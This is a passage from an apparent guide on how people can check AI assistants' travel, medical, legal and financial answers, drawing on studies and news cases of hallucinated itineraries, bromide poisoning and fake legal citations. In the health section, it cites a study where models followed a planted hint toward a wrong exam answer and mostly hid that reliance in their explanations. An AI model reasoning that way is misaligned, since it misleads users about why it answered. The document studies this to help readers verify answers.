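The study's adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjustment for participants' traits, looking for assumptions lowered the odds of an accurate verdict to 0.45 times the odds with no exercise. People also did better on drafts with errors, although the raw figures show them doing worse. A coding error that recorded accurate verdicts as inaccurate would explain both reversals. If so, looking for assumptions clearly helped. This explanation is a guess, and until it is confirmed or ruled out, the experiment is weak evidence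 either way.

A pause gives readers no evidence, so it can help only if they have information to reason from. Fok and Weld suggest that forcing people to stop and think could be more effective when explanations are easy to verify, because the thinking would take less effort. For example, an interface might hide the "book" button until the traveller had looked at the museum's own sentence about Monday opening.

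### Tools that wait to be opened

Designers can avoid annoying people by making a tool optional, but then few may use it. In the think-aloud study of 16 academic researchers, only two used Gemini, and neither used its double-check button, which compares an answer with Google search results. Two people are too few to generalize from, but the result agrees with the browsing records, in which people hardly ever opened the links in Google's AI summaries. Irons and colleagues replaced participants who had mostly not opened the supporting material, so their figures describe only how passages affect people who read them.

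Telling people that they can verify an answer doesn't seem to make them do it. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, varied the features of AI search answers and recorded which answers people were inclined to verify. Cues that encouraged verification didn't make people more inclined to verify. They were less inclined to when the sources were highly credible, and more inclined to when they already doubted the content. People may therefore take a "check this answer" label, like a padlock icon, as a sign that the matter is already being taken care of.

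Expressing doubt in the answer itself might prompt more checking. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot with six participants, who opened the source 70% of the time when an answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. Some of the sources had nothing to do with the answer. The result is tentative because the pilot was so small, but a larger study could test whether people who see a hedge are more likely to open the citation and notice that it doesn't match.

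### What the reader has to know already

Few of these experiments compare newcomers with experts on the same display. The small study by Mittal and colleagues did, and its novices rated a tool that laid out evidence as more useful than the experts did. For the other designs, the best guide to how well they would suit newcomers is what each one requires readers to do.

Readers need the least knowledge of the subject when they can check an answer against a short passage from a named source. Laypeople in the study by Irons and colleagues accepted only about a fifth of the wrong entries when given three paragraphs from a source. Readers can also use marks for uncertainty or disagreement without knowing the subject if they treat them as a list of things to look up, but they need a good deal of knowledge to decide from the marks alone whether the answer is right.

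*PaperTrail* requires expertise, because its readers have to decide whether a claim in a red card matters enough to add. That was reasonable to ask of NASA researchers, even on papers they hadn't read before. With the diagram of arguments for and against, a newcomer has to weigh medical statements she can't assess, which may be why people relied on its percentages instead. People looking for hidden assumptions in a travel plan need some idea of what could go wrong, and a chatbot that replies only with questions is little use to someone who came to it because she didn't know the answers.

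Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where even a drawn path helps only people who know that a path may not cross a wall. For the seasickness tablet, an interface could place the leaflet's warning about blood-pressure medicines beside the word "safe" in the itinerary. Even if the traveller didn't know how to apply the warning, she could see that the leaflet's advice was more cautious than the assistant's, and that would be enough reason for her to ask the pharmacist.

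## Checking travel plans, and what happens when errors get through

An interface can show the museum's hours beside the claim only because the museum publishes them. Much of what a traveller needs to know is unpublished, and some of what is published soon goes out of date. Residents are the experts on this subject and know most of it without looking it up. A hotel receptionist in the coastal city could glance at the itinerary and point out that the museum shuts on Mondays and that the late ferry stops running in September.

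Travel facts change with the season, and some changes get much more coverage than others. AFAR's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* describes how ChatGPT kept naming the chef of Golden Poppy, a restaurant in a Paris hotel, after it closed in June 2024. Journalists had written a lot about its opening in 2023 but little about the restaurant that replaced it. A model that learns from text will therefore tend to be more reliable about openings than closures.

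Travellers discover many errors only on arrival, when they have already paid for the journey and have few alternatives. They also have little chance to learn from these errors, because they may never return, and what they learned about the assistant in one town may not apply to the next. Someone who gets a bad restaurant tip in their own city can try another place next week and trust the assistant less about restaurants there.

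### How travellers react to errors they know about

Tourism researchers have mostly studied whether errors make people less willing to follow AI advice, rather than whether people notice the errors. Christensen, Hansen and Wilson (2025), in *Understanding the role and impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) hallucination*, surveyed 900 consumers within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. Many chose AI itineraries full of errors over sources such as TripAdvisor, government tourism websites and social media influencers. They trusted the AI to be more impartial and to tailor its advice to them.

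It makes sense to want impartial recommendations, since hotels may pay influencers for praise. But impartiality has little to do with whether a museum is open. A tourist board has reason to make the museum sound wonderful, but it gains nothing by sending people there on the wrong day. Tailoring a plan to someone's wishes doesn't make it more accurate either.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers*, ran six experiments based on the theory that information affects a decision more when it comes to mind easily and seems relevant. Participants were more willing to visit a place when ChatGPT's answer contained no incorrect information. Errors discouraged them when the errors were prominent or in the same domain, but less so when several domains were involved or when participants were concentrating on their original task. This is partly reasonable, because one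 wrong ferry time is a better reason to doubt an assistant's other ferry times than to doubt what it says about a cathedral. The effect of concentration is less reassuring, because people planning real trips are usually concentrating on the trip and so may give errors too little weight.

In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) showed 1,004 students at a Spanish university screenshots of ChatGPT's advice for three days in Barcelona. About half of them, the "hallucination" group, also read that two of the sights weren't close together, that the restaurant "Gourmet" didn't exist and that the suggested route was inadvisable. Because this group was told what was wrong, the experiment measures how people react to known errors and can't show whether they would have noticed the errors themselves.

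Even so, the students who knew about the errors reacted mildly. They rated the advice 3.93 out of 7 for accuracy, close to the middle of the scale, even though the plan included a restaurant that didn't exist. The other students rated it 4.53.

The errors had no statistically significant direct effect on students' intention to follow the itinerary (p = 0.083). The direct effect is what remains after accounting for lower ratings of accuracy, usefulness and trustworthiness. Errors did lower intention by reducing trust, and the estimated direct and indirect effects together suggest that the informed students were slightly less willing overall. These estimates are uncertain, though. Perceived accuracy fell by about 0.6 in one analysis and 0.15 in another, perhaps because the two used different measures.

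In a follow-up, 241 students also read a message about a friend who had planned a trip with ChatGPT. They were much more willing to follow the itinerary if the friend's trip had gone well (4.94 out of 7) than if it had gone badly (3.33). Rejón-Guardia and colleagues conclude that an error does more damage when people see it lead to a bad outcome. But their test of whether errors and bad outcomes reinforce each other gave p = 0.183, which they describe as significant although it is well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

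To test whether people detect errors, researchers could plant some in an itinerary without telling participants, let them use the web, and record what they look up. Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on undetected errors in travel comes from news reports.

### A canyon, a hot spring and a festival

In 2025, the BBC reported on two tourists in rural Peru who planned to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". A local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard them. They showed him a screenshot that he described as "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", according to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*. The canyon doesn't exist, and its name combines two places that have nothing to do with the description. The pair had spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road without a guide or a destination.

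The guide worried mainly about safety. He warned that such a mistake could leave people at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal, a quotation that also appears in Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*. The story rests on his account, and it has changed as other outlets have retold it. Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday* says the tourists hiked into the Andes, whereas Saueurs, in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, reports that the guide stopped them from going on.

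An article on a tour company's own website recommended Weldborough Hot Springs as a "tranquil haven" in the forests of north-east Tasmania. Weldborough is a real town with a freezing river and no hot springs. Ralphs (2026) reports in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* that the company had outsourced its marketing. Its owner, who blamed AI for the mistake, normally reviewed each post but was abroad when this one went out.

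The article appeared in July 2025, and in September people began asking at the Weldborough Hotel about the springs. Its owner, Kristy Probert, was soon getting about five phone calls a day and two or three visitors. One group of 24 drivers lost part of their holiday making a detour to get there, whereas the people who rang lost a few minutes.

Checking a neighbouring entry on the page wouldn't have exposed the error, because the list also included the real thermal springs at Hastings, in the south of the island.

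In Romania, many of the people misled had tried to check. On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived in Jurilovca, in the Danube Delta, for its Lipovan Borscht Festival, which was not held that year.

The false information began with people at travel agencies, who had been advertising excursions to the festival on social media since early summer, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September. *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* (Sîrbu, 2026) reports that none of the agencies had contacted the town hall. When the town hall asked them to withdraw the offers, some apologised, others dropped the trips without explanation, and a few insisted, citing the internet, that the festival was on.

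Many visitors said they had then asked an AI assistant. ChatGPT reportedly confirmed the festival for 4–5 September, and the town hall got the same false answer when it asked ChatGPT. It isn't clear where the dates came from. If ChatGPT took them from the agencies' offers, its answer wasn't independent confirmation of those offers. The most useful warning sign for a newcomer was that the agencies gave different dates.

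The mayor, Eugen Ion, argued that the town would have officially announced such a large event, so the lack of an announcement meant there was no festival. A resident can easily draw that conclusion, but a visitor who finds nothing on the town hall's page may think she is looking in the wrong place. She can still treat the missing announcement as evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the festival takes place in four years out of five. When it does, the town has announced it by the week before 95% of the time, and it never announces a festival it isn't holding. Finding no announcement then cuts the chance that the festival is on from 80% to

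(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 17%.

That is low enough to justify a phone call before a long coach trip.

Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports that there were 10 to 15 coaches and that the visitors stayed in Jurilovca anyway. The number of coaches is consistent with other Romanian reports, which describe hundreds of people. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports thousands of tourists and attributes the misinformation to "other AI systems" as well as ChatGPT. Software wrote that summary, and the local reports support neither detail.

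The guide, the hotel owner and the mayor all knew the truth without looking it up. The travellers could have avoided each of these journeys by messaging someone local.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Such cases make the news partly because they are odd, so they don't show how often itineraries contain errors. People usually put that rate at 90%. In Ralphs's report, Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism, attributes the figure to "empirical tourism research" without naming a study.

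AFAR quotes another academic on a 2024 study in which AI travel plans were free of errors only 10% of the time. That figure probably comes from a test by SEO Travel, a British marketing agency, which Travel News covered in May 2024 in *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray*. The figures and dates match, but that doesn't prove the connection.

Travolution's *Survey finds ChatGPT itineraries to be ‘riddled with inaccuracies’* reports that the agency had ChatGPT write ten two-day itineraries for each of ten cities and found at least one error in 90 of the 100. Just over half (52%) included a visit outside opening hours, and 24% recommended somewhere that had closed temporarily or permanently. The agency also noted that 30% included a Michelin-starred restaurant despite the cost, which is a budget concern rather than a factual error.

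The test used GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, so the figure doesn't show how accurate current assistants are. The agency also had a commercial reason to publicise poor results, and its director urged travel companies to tell customers about the value of human experts.

Even a sound version of the figure would reveal little about any single claim. If an itinerary contains n claims and each has an independent chance q of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

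1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each itinerary contains 20 claims, an error rate of about 11% per claim is enough to put at least one error in 90% of itineraries. At an error rate of 2%, a third of itineraries would still contain an error. Most of an assistant's itineraries can therefore contain mistakes even when nearly all of its claims are correct.

### How well travel systems support their recommendations

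In *VeriTrip*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had models write itineraries by searching a fixed collection of 8,210 web documents about 15 cities in China and the United States, including outdated and conflicting posts. The itineraries included details such as flight numbers, hotel names and opening hours. Software then scored the plans by comparing each detail with a database that people had checked against the documents.

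On complex requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 68.6% of details correct. Nine models from other companies got between 45% and 53%. All of these models are now out of date. The scoring was also strict, and a visit could count as an error if its length differed from the official recommendation.

Knowing which kinds of errors models make is more useful to a traveller than knowing the error rates. Models often got transport numbers and departure times wrong, and a mistake there can upset a whole day. When a first search failed, they tended to fill in the details from memory instead of searching again. An ordinary itinerary doesn't show which details came from memory, so the traveller could ask for a link for every train and ferry, then check those without links first.

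Nearly all the models searched less on simple requests than on complex ones, and got more of the details wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, got 40% of details right on simple requests and 49% on complex ones. A traveller who asks a quick question about one ferry therefore has no reason to assume that the assistant is more likely to have looked it up.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could support their suggestions with quotations from reviews. It used real Yelp reviews and 10,000 machine-written conversations about 2,400 restaurants, hotels and attractions in eight American cities. GPT-5.4-mini picked the reference answer from eight candidates 53% of the time, about twice as often as the best conventional search method. With 50 to 100 candidates, which is closer to choosing in a real city, it picked the reference answer 13% of the time, though some of its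 other choices would also have suited the traveller.

GPT-5.4-mini cited reviews less than the conventional methods did. Its quotations were almost always genuine, but they often didn't support its claims. A real quotation about a restaurant's lovely terrace, for example, doesn't show that the restaurant is quiet or cheap. In an automated test, reviews supported only about 4% of the model's claims, compared with 11% to 19% for the conventional methods. The test itself may partly explain such a low figure, but human raters also found the model's citations less precise than those of a conventional method. They did find its answers more informative and natural.

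The same model wrote the conversations and answered them, which may have made its results look better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-Flash picked the reference answer about 48% of the time on a smaller set.

When a traveller turned down a suggestion and gave a new requirement, GPT-5.4-mini's next suggestion was right 98.8% of the time. A traveller who tells an assistant what she dislikes about a restaurant may therefore get a better suggestion, but she still has to check whether the new restaurant is open.

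### Working through the itinerary

The traveller first ranks the claims by how serious an error in each would be for her. The table shows this ranking for the 12 claims that are easy to check. All the numbers are invented.

| Claim | Loss if wrong | Chance it is wrong | Average loss | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She needs no visa | £1,500 | 5% | £75.00 | The destination government's page |
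| The last ferry back across the bay leaves at 18:30 | £80 | 15% | £12.00 | The ferry company's timetable for her dates |
| The coast path leads to a sandy cove | £60 | 15% | £9.00 | A map, then the tourist office |
| The museum opens on Monday | £30 | 15% | £4.50 | The museum |
| The restaurant opens at 19:00 | £10 | 15% | £1.50 | The restaurant, on the day |
| Seven minor details | £2 each | 15% each | £2.10 in all | Nowhere |

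The first five claims account for £102 of the £104 at risk, and checking them takes about 25 minutes. Checking the seven minor details would take another 35 minutes, worth £8.75 at £15 an hour, to protect £2.10, so she leaves them unchecked.

Entry rules are the first thing to check because an error there can end the trip at the airport. CUHK Business School's *Can AI beat search engines for trip planning?* mentions a Spanish couple who followed ChatGPT's plan for a trip to Puerto Rico and couldn't board their flight because they lacked the right paperwork. False claims can also put people off a trip they could have taken. Which? found AI repeating a tabloid myth that Spain had banned British tourists. Travellers should read the official rules for their own passports, including those for any country where they change planes, before paying for anything they can't cancel.

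She then checks the three claims that need expertise, which aren't in the table because she can't estimate the losses herself. She asks a pharmacist about the seasickness tablet. If another of the three is that the coast path is safe in October, she asks a local guide or the office that manages the path. Hardy has seen AI give the wrong length, difficulty or weather conditions for day walks it suggests, and some of Tasmania's remote walks have no services or phone coverage.

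For transport, she checks the operator's timetable for her travel dates, starting with the last return journey. Saueurs describes two travellers who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike in Japan. At the top of the mountain, they found that it had given them the wrong hours for the ropeway down, and they were stuck in the dark.

People can check most claims about distance on a map. When a writer for AFAR asked Perplexity whether he could walk from the musician Prince's former home near Minneapolis to a restaurant, it called the walk "short". Google Maps showed a 38-minute walk along a busy highway. ChatGPT gave another traveller a campervan route that went straight across Lake Michigan.

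She should also confirm that every unfamiliar place exists. She looks for the cove on a map and then asks someone nearby, such as the tourist office or her hotel. Asking matters most in remote areas, where a map may leave out a real beach and an online listing may repeat an invented one. Her question should be open, as it should be with an assistant, such as "What is at the end of the coast path?" For a festival or market, she looks for an announcement with this year's date and calls the organiser if she can't find one.

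A traveler who can't check beforehand whether 20 minutes is enough to get from the train to the ferry can take an earlier train. The assistant's answer is just as likely to be wrong, but an error would do much less harm. Booking a hotel she can cancel also limits the harm from errors in the rest of the plan.

Suppose the itinerary is wrong about the museum's Monday hours, the last ferry and a minor detail, that the cathedral has a step-free side entrance. If her checks work, she catches the first two errors. Missing the third does not affect this traveller, because she can climb the steps.

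### When a false accessibility claim defeats the trip

For a traveller who uses a wheelchair, the cathedral entrance is one of the most important details to check. Armenio and Leonelli (2026) point out in *Measuring the Inaccessible* that wrongly describing a site as inaccessible does far less harm than wrongly describing it as accessible. The first error loses the site a visitor. A disabled traveller who relies on a false claim about a step-free route or an adapted toilet loses money and dignity and is left fatigued.

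A visit also depends on several claims all being right. She may need a lift at the station, a ramp onto the ferry, a level path, a step-free entrance and an adapted toilet. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 77% (0.95⁵), and a single error may spoil the day.

Checking with the official source is less reliable for accessibility than for opening hours. Armenio and Leonelli had Claude Fable 5 search the web and score five archaeological parks in Spain and Italy on seven aspects of accessibility. They compared its scores with those of a trained assessor who had visited the parks. The model found enough evidence for 23 of the 35 scores, and those differed from the assessor's by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale.

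Several of the larger differences between the model's scores and the assessor's arose where the model relied on the parks' own publicity. The model gave one park five out of five for physical access because its materials described it as "fully accessible", while the assessor gave it four. It gave another park four for technology because the park had announced a virtual-reality display, but the assessor found the display less effective than the publicity suggested and gave it two. Official materials also described the Valle dei Templi in Sicily as "fully accessible", while independent reports mentioned steep slopes and little accessible parking. The assessor's scores are an imperfect standard too, since they come from one person, but she had visited the parks.

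The word "accessible" can also mean different things to a wheelchair user, a blind visitor and someone who tires easily. A traveller will learn more by asking about specific details, such as the number of steps, the width of the door or whether the lift is working this week. Recent accounts from visitors with similar needs can fill in what the official page leaves out.

The model didn't invent any facilities in the first test or in two later runs with other Claude models. Armenio and Leonelli credit their instructions, which required evidence for every score and allowed the model to leave a score blank. A traveller can give an assistant the same instructions, but a blank or a low score doesn't prove that a facility is missing. In the later runs, one park's score for sensory provision fell to two because its accessibility page couldn't be retrieved that day. The assessor had given it four.

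### Who pays for the mistake

A traveller usually bears the consequences of an assistant's error, but a company may have to pay if the error came from its own chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on inaccurate fare information from the airline's chatbot. According to Armenio and Leonelli, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and found that it couldn't disclaim responsibility for its automated system's statements.

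The decision came from a tribunal in one Canadian province, so courts elsewhere may rule differently. It also concerned a company's statements about its own fares. A customer who got the same wrong information from a general assistant would have a much weaker case against the airline, because the airline hadn't told her anything. The Tasmanian hot springs example falls between the two, since the tour company published the article but was describing a place it didn't run.

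This gives the traveller another reason to ask the company that sells the ticket about fares and refunds. If the company's chatbot answers, she should check the answer against the written conditions before she pays, and save a copy of the conversation in case she later needs proof.

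## Checking health, legal and financial advice

Advice applies a general rule to one person's circumstances, so it can be wrong even when every general statement in it is right. Suppose a traveller with glaucoma, an eye disease, asks only whether a seasickness tablet is safe to take with her blood-pressure medicine. The assistant might correctly answer that the two medicines don't interact. But some seasickness tablets are unsuitable for people with certain kinds of glaucoma, and she didn't mention hers because she didn't know it mattered.

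To advise her well, the assistant needs the right rule and the relevant facts about her, and it has to apply the rule to the facts correctly. If the chances of these are r, f and a, and a failure in any of them spoils the advice, the chance that the advice is right is

r × f × a.

With invented values of 95%, 70% and 90%, the chance is about 60%. It rises only to 63% if she confirms the rule at an official source, but to about 86% if she makes sure the assistant has all the relevant facts.

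Errors in advice can also stay hidden much longer than errors in an itinerary. A worker who picks the wrong pension may not find out for thirty years, and someone wrongly told that she can't claim a benefit may never find out. An assistant's track record, often a newcomer's best evidence, is therefore much less reliable here. Luck makes it even less reliable, since most coughs clear up whatever the patient does and a bad investment can rise for years.

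*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. Bromide can be a correct substitute in cleaning products. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no question about what the substitute was for.

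### Where medical answers get lost

The best evidence on how the public uses medical advice from AI assistants comes from a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to list the conditions they had considered and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

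Three groups used an assistant based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
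| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were about 1.8 times as high. The models alone chose the best course of action 56% of the time on average, while the people using them did so at most 44% of the time, about the same as the control group.

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. The larger drop came after the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition.

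Missing information explains much of the first loss. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

A question like that can steer the answer as well as narrow it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three models 100 medical exam questions, which they normally answered correctly 86% to 92% of the time. When the researchers added a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A patient's guess is a weaker hint than a statement that "the correct answer is option B", but she would still do better to describe her symptoms first and leave out her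 theory.

The second loss arose because participants had to choose among the assistant's suggestions. The assistants mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the assistant's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another took a better approach, holding back some information and then using it to test the conditions the assistant suggested.

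The models also made mistakes. When two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the assistant told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The communication problems may take longer to fix, because even a better model can't use a symptom the user leaves out unless it asks about it. The participants were also acting out written scenarios. A real patient can answer questions about how the pain feels, but may be frightened and has no written scenario listing the important symptoms.

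### When the assistant asks the questions

Doctors avoid the first loss by interviewing their patients, and an assistant can do the same. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five assistants built on Gemini. One let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if one of its top five entries matched the diagnosis a clinician had given the user.

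The assistants that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that didn't. Those that worked through the standard questions doctors learn were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for those that chose their own questions. This difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the assistants did, but the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone.

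The comparison covers only the minority of users who reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or misremembered. A list of five conditions is also more likely to include the right one than a single answer is. The user still has to work out which of the five she has, the step at which Bean and colleagues' participants lost the most accuracy.

Specialised medical systems now do far better than the models in the Oxford-led study. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose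 ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It asks about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

The physicians were generalists, who would normally send such unusual cases to a specialist. Even so, the results leave little doubt that AI can diagnose many illnesses very well from good information. They don't show how well a patient at home would do using AI, because the simulated cases supplied findings on request and a patient can't order her own blood test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test didn't establish how patients would fare, and that Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

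For a patient at home, the most urgent question is often how soon to seek care, and the evidence on that is less settled. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Researchers gave it 60 cases, each in 16 variations. It recommended care that was too slow in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

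A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), tested six leading models on the four cases behind the emergency figure. The models recommended care that was too slow 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they could answer freely. But all of those free answers recommended same-day care, and most set out a plan that depended on what the patient said next. The reply argues that a fair test would let the model ask questions first. Until such tests settle the matter, someone with symptoms that could be an emergency should call the emergency number rather than spend time checking the assistant's reassurance, since delay may be the most harmful mistake they can make.

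### Whether lay readers notice bad medical advice

About two-thirds of British adults trust chatbots at least somewhat on health, so it matters whether they can spot a wrong answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians sort a model's answers to patients' questions by accuracy and then showed a selection to the public. In one experiment, 96 people judged whether the answers were valid. They said yes to 95% of the model's accurate answers, 87% of its inaccurate ones and 81% of answers written by doctors.

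The ratio of 95% to 87% is about 1.09, so if an answer is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, a lay reader's approval raises the chance that it is accurate only from 50% to 52%. The model was GPT-3, whose answers are a poor guide to what assistants write today. Physicians had doubts about many of the "inaccurate" answers but didn't consider them plainly wrong, which made them harder for readers to judge.

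Readers did much better in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers on five common problems. On average, participants rated 75% of the accurate answers and 23% of the inaccurate ones as accurate, a ratio of about 3.3. If half of all answers were accurate, an answer that a reader rated as accurate would have about a 77% chance of being so.

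People accepted some wrong answers far more often than others. Only 11% accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, but 27% accepted it for chest pain and 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. Both can be signs of something serious. People have probably had heartburn often enough to know what helps. But each problem had only one wrong answer, so the wording may matter as much as the subject. The researchers also decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's review.

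Readers' confidence in understanding health information had no detectable link to how much they trusted the answers. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether readers said they would seek a second opinion.

Lay readers also have trouble telling a good answer from a better one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians rated three models' answers to 30 real patients' questions and found clear differences in quality, while ten laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that clarity is a poor basis for choosing between two medical answers.

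### What people do with the advice

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 people in May 2024 where they had looked for health information online in the past year, whether they had cross-checked it and whether they had followed it. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 12 (19%) had cross-checked the information and 30 (48%) had followed it, so at least 18 had followed a chatbot's health information without reporting that they cross-checked it.

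Search engine users were more likely to cross-check what they found (half had) and to follow it (63% had). Yun and Bickmore suggest that chatbot users may have followed advice less often out of caution, but cautious people would probably also check more. Perhaps search engine users check more because a results page offers several sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer.

People also checked search results and chatbot answers differently. For search results, the most common check was asking a health professional, which 40 people mentioned. None of the dozen people who checked a chatbot's answer mentioned doing this. They searched Google, visited reputable health websites or read professional publications, which can confirm a general rule but can't apply it to the patient. With so few people checking chatbot answers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

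### Law and money

Lay readers seem to find legal advice from a model at least as persuasive as a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on the model's than on a lawyer's. In a separate experiment, people could tell the model's text from a lawyer's better than chance, so the preference probably doesn't come from mistaking the model for a lawyer. Preferring the model's advice isn't an error if it is as good as a lawyer's, but the preference doesn't help a lay reader find out whether it is.

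Models can answer many legal questions correctly, as the test on Colombian law showed, but consumers' questions are messier. In November 2025, the consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about subjects including money, law and consumer rights. Its experts gave the tools overall scores ranging from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores covered qualities such as clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they aren't error rates, and all of the tools have changed since.

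The kinds of error are more informative than the scores. One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, although the limit for these British tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, so their advice carried over the user's mistake. Some tools also told people with slow broadband that they could leave their contract without a penalty, which is true only if the provider has signed up to a voluntary code. Someone who looked up the code would find the rule there, but would also need to check that their provider was on the list of members.

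In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer appealed unsuccessfully against a £3,265 penalty for failing to report that she owed capital gains tax. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier cases that other taxpayers had supposedly won. All nine were fake, and the tribunal concluded that an AI system had generated them. It accepted that she hadn't known they were fake or how to check them. Anyone can look up British judgments on free public websites, but she had never heard of these sites.

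A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists. Deciding whether it helps the taxpayer is much harder, because the ruling may depend on facts that differ from hers.

### Splitting the advice into parts

A newcomer can't judge advice as a whole, but she can separate the parts she can check from the part she can't. Suppose a tenant's landlord keeps £600 of her deposit to pay for repainting. She asks an assistant, which tells her that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear and that she has 30 days to complain. (The rules in this example are invented.)

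She starts by asking, "Which facts about my situation would change your advice?" The assistant might ask whether she is a tenant or a lodger, when she moved out, and whether she signed a list of the flat's condition. If the 30-day limit applies only to tenants and she is a lodger, asking this keeps her from relying on the wrong rule.

The assistant may not ask about something important, so she needs a list of relevant facts from another source. Official forms work well because their designers had to ask about everything that affects the outcome. A benefits application has questions about savings and who else lives in the home. The leaflet in a box of tablets lists the conditions a patient should tell her doctor about, and the traveller would find glaucoma there.

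Then she asks the assistant to state the general rule and its exceptions, say where it applies and when it took effect, and link to the official text. In a separate question, she asks how the rule applies to her and which of her facts each step uses. If the assistant writes that the paint had "only ordinary wear" and she never told it about the paint, it has assumed a fact that may decide the case.

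The rule is the part she can check herself, on the website of the government, regulator or tax authority responsible. She reads the exceptions too, and makes sure the page covers her region and the current year, since the assistant may have given an old rule or another country's. She should copy any deadline from the official page, since missing one can lose her a case she would otherwise have won.

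She still has to judge how the rule applies to her case, such as whether scuffed paint after three years counts as ordinary wear. The official page often offers no more than "it depends". If a wrong answer would cause only a small loss and she can undo the step, she can reasonably act on the assistant's view, for example by writing to the landlord. If the loss would be large or permanent, a professional should check the answer before she signs, pays, stops a medicine or lets a deadline pass.

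### What a human expert costs

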